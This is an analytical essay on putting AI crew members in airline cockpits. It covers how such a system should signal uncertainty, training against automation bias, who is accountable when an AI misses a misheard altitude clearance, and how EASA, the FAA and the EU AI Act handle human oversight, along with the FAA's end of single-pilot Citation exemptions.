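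Software could also learn how much a pilot wants to hear. Neogi and colleagues describe an experiment led by Collins Aerospace, in which a program learned when to report disagreements between position sensors. The preferences it learned settled after about 35 trials, and it raised fewer false alarms when it learned separate preferences for different phases of flight. However, a script simulated the pilot. A real pilot who was complacent and kept dismissing alerts might train the program not to report something important. It would be safer to let the pilot adjust minor messages while keeping the thresholds for challenges fixed.

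### How it should express uncertainty

Wickens and colleagues recommend that a decision aid show when it's less confident, so that people are less likely to accept a wrong answer. One of the interviewed pilots said a captain can get a sense of a young co-pilot by talking to them, but asked of an AI, "How does it tell how good it is?"

An AI crew member probably shouldn't express its confidence as a percentage. A pilot who hears "eight thousand, 83% confidence" has to decide what to do about the 17% chance that the AI misheard. A few fixed phrases, each tied to an action, would be simpler. "I heard eight thousand" could mean that the pilot should compare it with the altitude setting. "I heard eight or nine thousand" could mean that someone should ask the controller, and "I didn't hear the clearance" could mean that the AI has made no check.

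The phrases are useful only if the AI uses them correctly, and an LLM's statement of confidence may not be reliable. Developers can test this by comparing the AI's transcripts with recordings. As with false alarms, if about 3,000 confident reports, or 150 flights' worth, contain no errors, developers can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. The recordings should include difficult radio conditions, because an AI that is well calibrated on clear speech may be overconfident in noise.

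### Training the pilot and the AI together

Ziakkas, Sarikaya and Henneberry (2026), in *Training Challenges in Human*, argue that pilots should practise with an AI that behaves ambiguously. In the simulator, it might recommend something defensible but odd when no answer is clearly right. Pilots would learn to say aloud that they are unsure, explain how the AI's output differs from what they expected, and question it in a structured way. Instructors would assess both the outcome of the flight and how the crew dealt with the confusion.

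These are proposals, and Ziakkas and colleagues report no trial of them. They resemble crew resource management, but training may work less well against automation bias than against a first officer's reluctance to speak up. Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions didn't prevent the bias, and that it affected teams as well as individuals. Joint training is probably still worthwhile, because pilots need to learn the AI's limits and rehearse the disagreement protocol, including the cases in which they have to give way.

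The remedy for complacency with the best experimental support is to give the task back to the pilot from time to time. According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, it is well established in experiments that this helps. It would also give pilots practice at the task. The experiments measured how well people monitor simulated automation, so they don't show whether the benefit lasts over months of airline flying.

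Other remedies have less evidence to support them. Casner and Schooler suggest reminders that help pilots return to an interrupted task, and teaching pilots how badly people do two things at once. They also mention an attempt to improve monitoring with electronic checklists, which raised the concern that more automation might make pilots less involved. Fixed phrases for uncertainty, plan approvals that expire, and the altitude protocol are proposals supported only by reasoning. The rule that collision warnings take priority and the F-16's brief takeover have been used in service, but each covers one narrow hazard.

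An airline could use the altitude check to test returning control to the pilot fairly cheaply. On one flight in ten, the pilot would make all the checks and the AI would listen, speaking only if the pilot missed an error. A pilot who flies 500 flights a year would practise on 1,000 clearances. The airline would also learn how many errors its pilots still catch unaided, and whether that number falls as they get used to the AI. Pilots might be less careful than if they were alone, because they would know the AI was still listening. They would have to practise catching the AI's own errors in a simulator, since nobody should plant a wrong altitude on a flight with passengers.

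## Who is accountable, and what do the rules require?

A pilot who supervises an AI crew member also answers for what it does, because aviation law puts one person in charge of every flight. Under the US federal regulation *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, published online in the eCFR, that pilot answers directly for how the crew operates the aircraft and has the last word on it. Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 international treaty on civil aviation, similarly makes the pilot in command responsible "whether manipulating the controls or not", so captains remain responsible when the first officer or the autopilot is flying.

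Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), US airline captains have full authority over the other crew members and their duties, even duties the captain isn't licensed to perform. The rule dates from 1964, when many airliners still carried specialists such as flight engineers. Captains have therefore long commanded work they couldn't do themselves, so not knowing how an AI works wouldn't in itself stop a captain from commanding it. But a flight engineer was licensed and could explain a reading when the captain asked.

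The same regulations make the airline responsible for operational control, meaning the authority to start, conduct and end a flight. The captain is in charge on board but has never been solely accountable for what happens.

### The two-pilot rules

US operating rules require at least two pilots on an airliner, one as pilot in command and the other as second in command. European rules require two on any jet that an airline flies at night or on instruments. Separately, an aircraft's type certificate, the approval of its design, sets a minimum crew for any flight.

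An AI that took over much of the second pilot's work might help a manufacturer show that one pilot could handle a new airliner. But the operating rules would still require a second pilot unless regulators changed them or granted an exemption. Changing those rules alone wouldn't allow single-pilot flights on today's airliners, because their type certificates are for two pilots.

An airline couldn't name an AI as second in command. In law, the AI is part of the aircraft's equipment. The rule on who may serve in an airline crew applies to a "person" with the right certificate. US aviation regulations count companies as persons too, but only a human can meet the age, medical and training requirements for an airline pilot's certificate.

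### Duties without a licence

An airline can assign duties to equipment. If its procedures give an AI the job of checking the selected altitude, the AI has that duty in the practical sense that people rely on it, but it can't be held accountable for a failure.

A pilot's licence shows that one person has passed certain tests, and the regulator can suspend it if the pilot flies badly. The nearest equivalent for an AI is the approval of a particular software version in a particular aircraft, which a regulator can also withdraw. Suspending one pilot leaves the airline's other pilots flying, but a fault in the AI is present in every copy of that version. If an airline had cut its crews because of the AI, withdrawing the approval could ground its fleet, so a regulator might be reluctant to act on a few errors.

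Fines and suspensions also give pilots a reason to be careful, but an AI has no career or money to lose. Only the companies behind it can be penalized or made to pay compensation. On most international flights, the Montreal Convention of 1999 makes the airline compensate injured passengers up to a set limit, even if it wasn't at fault. The airline can then try to recover the money from whoever caused the accident. Passengers don't have to prove whether the pilot or the AI made the mistake, but the companies may spend years arguing about it.

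### Who answers for a missed altitude?

Suppose an airline has assigned the altitude check to an AI. On a noisy frequency, the controller clears the aircraft to 8,000 feet. The captain, who is flying, hears "six thousand" and sets it. The AI also transcribes the clearance as "six thousand", so it finds no mismatch and gives no alert. The aircraft descends through 8,000 feet, the captain climbs sharply in response to a collision warning, and two passengers who are not wearing seat belts are hurt. Investigators learn that the supplier had updated the AI's speech recognition a month before the flight.

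| Party | What it could have known | What it controlled | Evidence it should keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | What the radio call sounded like, but not that the AI had misheard it | The altitude setting and any check the procedures left to the pilot | Their own report of the event, with what they heard and expected |
| Airline | Reports from other crews about missed or false challenges | Procedures, training, and whether to keep using the AI | Those reports, its response to them, and the software version on each aircraft |
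| Aircraft manufacturer | How a missed check could combine with other failures | The AI's connections to the radio and displays, and the tests an update had to pass | The safety assessment and the results of tests in the whole aircraft |
| AI supplier | How each version performed on clear and noisy calls | The training data, the model and the update | Test recordings, results for every version, and a record of what changed |
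| Regulator | What the applicants submitted and what airlines reported | The conditions of approval and the power to withdraw it | What it examined, what it accepted unexamined, and why |

The captain set the wrong altitude and remains responsible for the flight, but whether the captain was careless depends partly on the airline's procedures. If they still required the pilot to point at the altitude window and state the cleared altitude, investigators would ask whether the captain did so. If the airline had dropped that step because the AI was now making the check, the captain may have done what the employer asked. The cockpit voice recording could help show whether the captain stated the altitude, but many recorders keep only the last two hours, so a crew that continued a long flight might overwrite it.

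The airline decided to rely on the AI. If two other crews had reported misheard clearances since the update and nobody had followed up, the airline would bear much of the responsibility. If the captain's flight were the first to have trouble, attention would shift to the companies that tested the update.

The supplier may have believed that the new version was better. Suppose nine calls in ten are clear. The update cuts the AI's mishearing rate from 1% to 0.5% on clear calls but raises it from 5% to 8% on noisy ones. Its overall error rate falls from 1.4% to 1.25%. But with the pilot error rates used earlier, 0.5% on clear calls and 5.5% on noisy ones, the number of errors that get past both pilot and AI rises from about 3.2 to 4.6 per 10,000 clearances. If the supplier reported only the average, the manufacturer would see an improvement even though the cross-check had become worse.

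The manufacturer is better placed than the supplier to notice this because it knows what the AI's transcription is for. It should have required separate results for noisy calls before accepting an update. The regulator could have made those results a condition of approval. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask how a developer will detect declining performance after deployment, and what documents, audit access and test evidence they need. After the 737 MAX crashes, congressional investigators criticised the FAA for relying too heavily on Boeing's own work, so a regulator can't expect to escape blame when an applicant leaves something out.

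Whoever builds the AI should have it record its own checks. For each clearance, the record would hold the audio, the AI's transcription, the selected altitude, the result of the comparison and the software version. Without this record, investigators couldn't tell whether the AI mistranscribed the clearance, lost the radio signal or never made the check.

One party's responsibility doesn't have to reduce another's. The captain can be at fault for mishearing the clearance while the supplier is also at fault for poor testing.

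### The moral crumple zone

People may blame the captain anyway. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human in an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which folds in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they could barely control, which protects the technology and the companies behind it.

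One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft. All 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious mistakes, but she argues that explanations centred on them understated the role of the automation, which had left them with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in a confusing situation.

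The manufacturer of an AI crew member could tell the regulator that the pilot will catch the AI's errors, while the airline tells the pilot to rely on the AI. After an accident, both could point to the rule that the captain is responsible for everything. This problem seems particularly likely at EASA's Level 2B, where the system makes some decisions but the pilot remains accountable for them.

Blame for an accident can extend beyond the person most directly involved to managers and companies. After the Überlingen collision, a man who had lost his wife and children killed the controller who had been on duty. But in 2007 a Swiss court convicted four managers of the controller's employer, Skyguide, of negligent homicide. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a US criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Both outcomes came years after the crashes and depended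 on evidence from inside the companies.

The idea can be taken too far, because a pilot who ignores a clear challenge, or approves every action without looking, has some control and has failed to use it. A fair test is whether the pilot had the information, the time and the means to prevent the outcome. In the altitude case, the captain had a little over two and a half minutes and a working radio, but no sign that anything was wrong. If the AI had displayed "clearance unclear" and the captain had carried on, the captain would bear much more of the responsibility.

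### Europe's rules for AI in aviation

EASA is writing rules in stages, and none of them yet says how an airline could use an AI crew member.

| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal, NPA 2025-07 | General requirements for trustworthy AI at Levels 1 and 2 | Published 10 November 2025 for a three-month consultation, now closed |
| Second proposal | How those requirements apply in each area of aviation | Planned for 2026, but still to come on 10 September |
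| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Guidance that adds Level 3 and further types of AI | Published 3 June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |

A notice of proposed amendment (NPA) is a draft that EASA publishes for comment before it changes its rules or specifications. Ryan reported on 10 September 2026 that EASA had not published its responses to the comments on the first proposal. Developers therefore know roughly what evidence EASA will want, but not the final wording or how it will apply to a cockpit.

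The first proposal covers systems that use supervised or unsupervised machine learning, and includes guidance on human factors and ethics. EASA intends to deal with generative AI later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. Because the proposal leaves out LLMs, it might suit a trained drowsiness detector but wouldn't give the developer of a conversational co-pilot a complete route to approval. The draft concept paper adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and symbolic AI (reasoning with explicit rules). EASA says its Level 3 guidance opens the way to operations in which the human is remote or absent, but the guidance is only for exploring such operations and doesn't give permission to start them.

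Developers don't have to wait for the finished rules. EASA says it already applies its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a new feature in a particular design. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expects the first approvals to be for systems that warn of a runway overrun, followed by systems that detect traffic. Both would warn the crew without changing its size.

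The EU's general AI law, the AI Act, applies to aircraft only indirectly. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. If these duties applied directly to the altitude monitor, its developer would have to give pilots a way to reject the monitor's correction and make clear to them when the monitor wasn't listening.

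For aircraft, though, the Act leaves the detailed rules to aviation law. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that lawmakers must take the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, "into account" when they write certain aviation rules on AI safety components. The amended provisions cover aircraft design and airworthiness, air traffic management and drones, but not pilot licensing or airline operations, where the rules on crews are. EASA says its first proposal is meant to serve the areas named in Article 108 and allow for others later.

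Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* sets EASA's guidance beside the corresponding articles of the Act, including Article 14. EASA's 2026 conference paper warns that placing a human "in the loop" isn't enough, which matters a great deal for the moral crumple zone. It suggests asking whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. An override button would do little to meet that test if the pilot had no reason to press it.

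### The American approach to AI assurance

Like EASA's concept papers, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is non-binding guidance. In it, the FAA wants to use existing safety processes where it can, start with lower-risk applications, and build on standards that industry develops.

The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. A developer can test a fixed version and install it on every aircraft. If a system kept adapting to each pilot, the tested version would soon be out of date, and two aircraft in the same fleet might behave differently. The model in the altitude case falls between the two, because it stays fixed until it is updated but needs new evidence after each update.

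The FAA advises against personifying AI and wants developers to treat it as a tool for which people remain responsible. Under that approach, the developer of an AI crew member would have to show that each function works and couldn't rely on a comparison with a good first officer.

In 2025 the agency proposed rules for drones flying beyond their operators' sight that would place responsibility mainly on the operating company rather than on individual pilots. That could be a model for aircraft that nobody is flying in the usual sense. It would suit an airliner less well, because the captain is at the controls and could end up sharing the company's responsibility despite having had little say in the design.

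### Why the FAA ended single-pilot flights in older Citations

For more than 40 years, the FAA issued exemptions that let trained pilots fly certain older Cessna Citation business jets alone, although the type certificates required two pilots. The models include the Citation I, II, V, Ultra, Bravo and Encore. The FAA ended this arrangement with a new policy that took effect on 29 September 2026.

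When the FAA granted the first single-pilot exemption in 1984, it reasoned that no data specifically showed these flights to be less safe, and that allowing them would produce data for later decisions. The *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (FAA, 2026) explains why the agency changed its position.

One reason was widespread rule-breaking. The exemptions belonged to training providers, who trained and tested pilots and signed their logbooks. A review that began in 2024 found incomplete records, flight training in ground-based devices when the exemption required an aircraft, and improper tests, some with falsified records. Of the 14 smaller training providers with exemptions, 13 lost them or failed to get an extension because they broke the conditions or didn't answer the agency's questions.

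The notice also reports that, over 18 years, the older Citations flown by one pilot had about twice as many accidents per aircraft as other small Citations designed for single-pilot flying. It mentions a crash in May 2025 that killed six people on board and injured eight on the ground. The pilot had received an improper test six months earlier, though investigators had not yet determined the cause of the crash.

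Finally, the arrangement was hard to oversee. A training provider had no further involvement with pilots after approving them, so a pilot might keep flying alone without knowing that the provider had lost its exemption. AVweb's *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* quotes the agency's conclusion that the exemptions "do not provide an equivalent level of safety".

The accident figures don't show how much a second pilot helps, because both groups of aircraft had one pilot. AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026) reports that Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, described the comparison as one between single-pilot and two-pilot flights, but the notice doesn't make that comparison. Counting accidents per aircraft is also crude, because if the older jets flew twice as many hours a year, they would have twice as many accidents per aircraft even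 if each hour was equally safe. The older jets also differ in design, and some of their pilots had been badly trained.

Two industry groups, the National Business Aviation Association and Citation Jet Pilots, asked for a pause of at least 90 days and for the accident data. They argued that the decision also punished operators who had followed the rules, as AVweb's *Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions* reports. In October Bedford said he was willing to keep talking, including about combining extra training with approved aircraft modifications. According to AVweb's *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path*, the FAA had announced no policy change.

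The decision covered private and business jets with no AI crew member, so it didn't address AI. Some small Citations may still fly with one pilot, and the notice describes variants that need a second pilot unless they carry specified extra equipment. So American regulators already accept that equipment can make a second pilot unnecessary in some small jets, though these are very different from an airliner with 200 passengers.

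Bedford told the conference that the FAA shouldn't consider an exemption without "at least an equivalent level of safety", which a developer would have to prove. An absence of bad data was enough in 1984, but it would be a poor basis for approving an AI now. If airlines ever fly with smaller crews and an AI, regulators should collect accident and error rates per flight hour from the start, both for those flights and for comparable two-pilot flights.

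A supplier that sells an AI model and then stops tracking it would have much the same oversight problem as the training providers. Each approval should therefore require the airline to know which version it is using, report errors and stop using the AI when the approval ends.

### AI supports, humans command

The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the international pilots' federation IFALPA want people to stay in charge of decisions as well as flights. Their joint position would limit AI to presenting options for pilots to choose from. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the ECA also wants transparency and considers systems unsuitable if users can't inspect their workings ("black boxes").

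The associations have a good argument about blame. If only pilots make decisions, everyone knows who made them, and a manufacturer can't give its system authority while leaving the crew to face the consequences. Pilots' jobs are also at stake, which is a reason to examine the associations' position carefully but doesn't make it wrong. Manufacturers and airlines have a financial interest in the opposing position.

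A person can arguably be in command without making every decision. Captains are already accountable when a first officer flies the approach or an autopilot controls how far the control surfaces move. In a few emergencies, such as a loss of cabin pressure, requiring a human decision would make people less safe because the pilots may have passed out.

The rule could create the moral crumple zone that the associations want to avoid. If an AI gathers the facts, lists the options, recommends one and gives the pilot ten seconds to accept, the pilot has formally made the decision but had little control over it. The AI's developers would have had more influence, yet the pilot's acceptance would protect them from blame.

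Unlike an AI, a first officer has passed tests of judgement as well as skill. A first officer can also explain a decision afterwards, whereas an LLM's explanation may not give the real reason for what the model did. This is a good argument for letting an AI act alone only on tasks whose right answer people can specify and test in advance.

The World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (2026), which is about air taxis, argues that aviation should define a machine's authority as well as certify the machine. An airliner's operating approval could do this by listing the few actions the AI may take without a pilot's consent, the conditions for each, and the organisation that authorised it. The captain would remain in command and could cancel any of these actions. If one of these actions went wrong while the captain was unconscious, or before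 anyone could have reacted, the companies that designed and approved it would be responsible.
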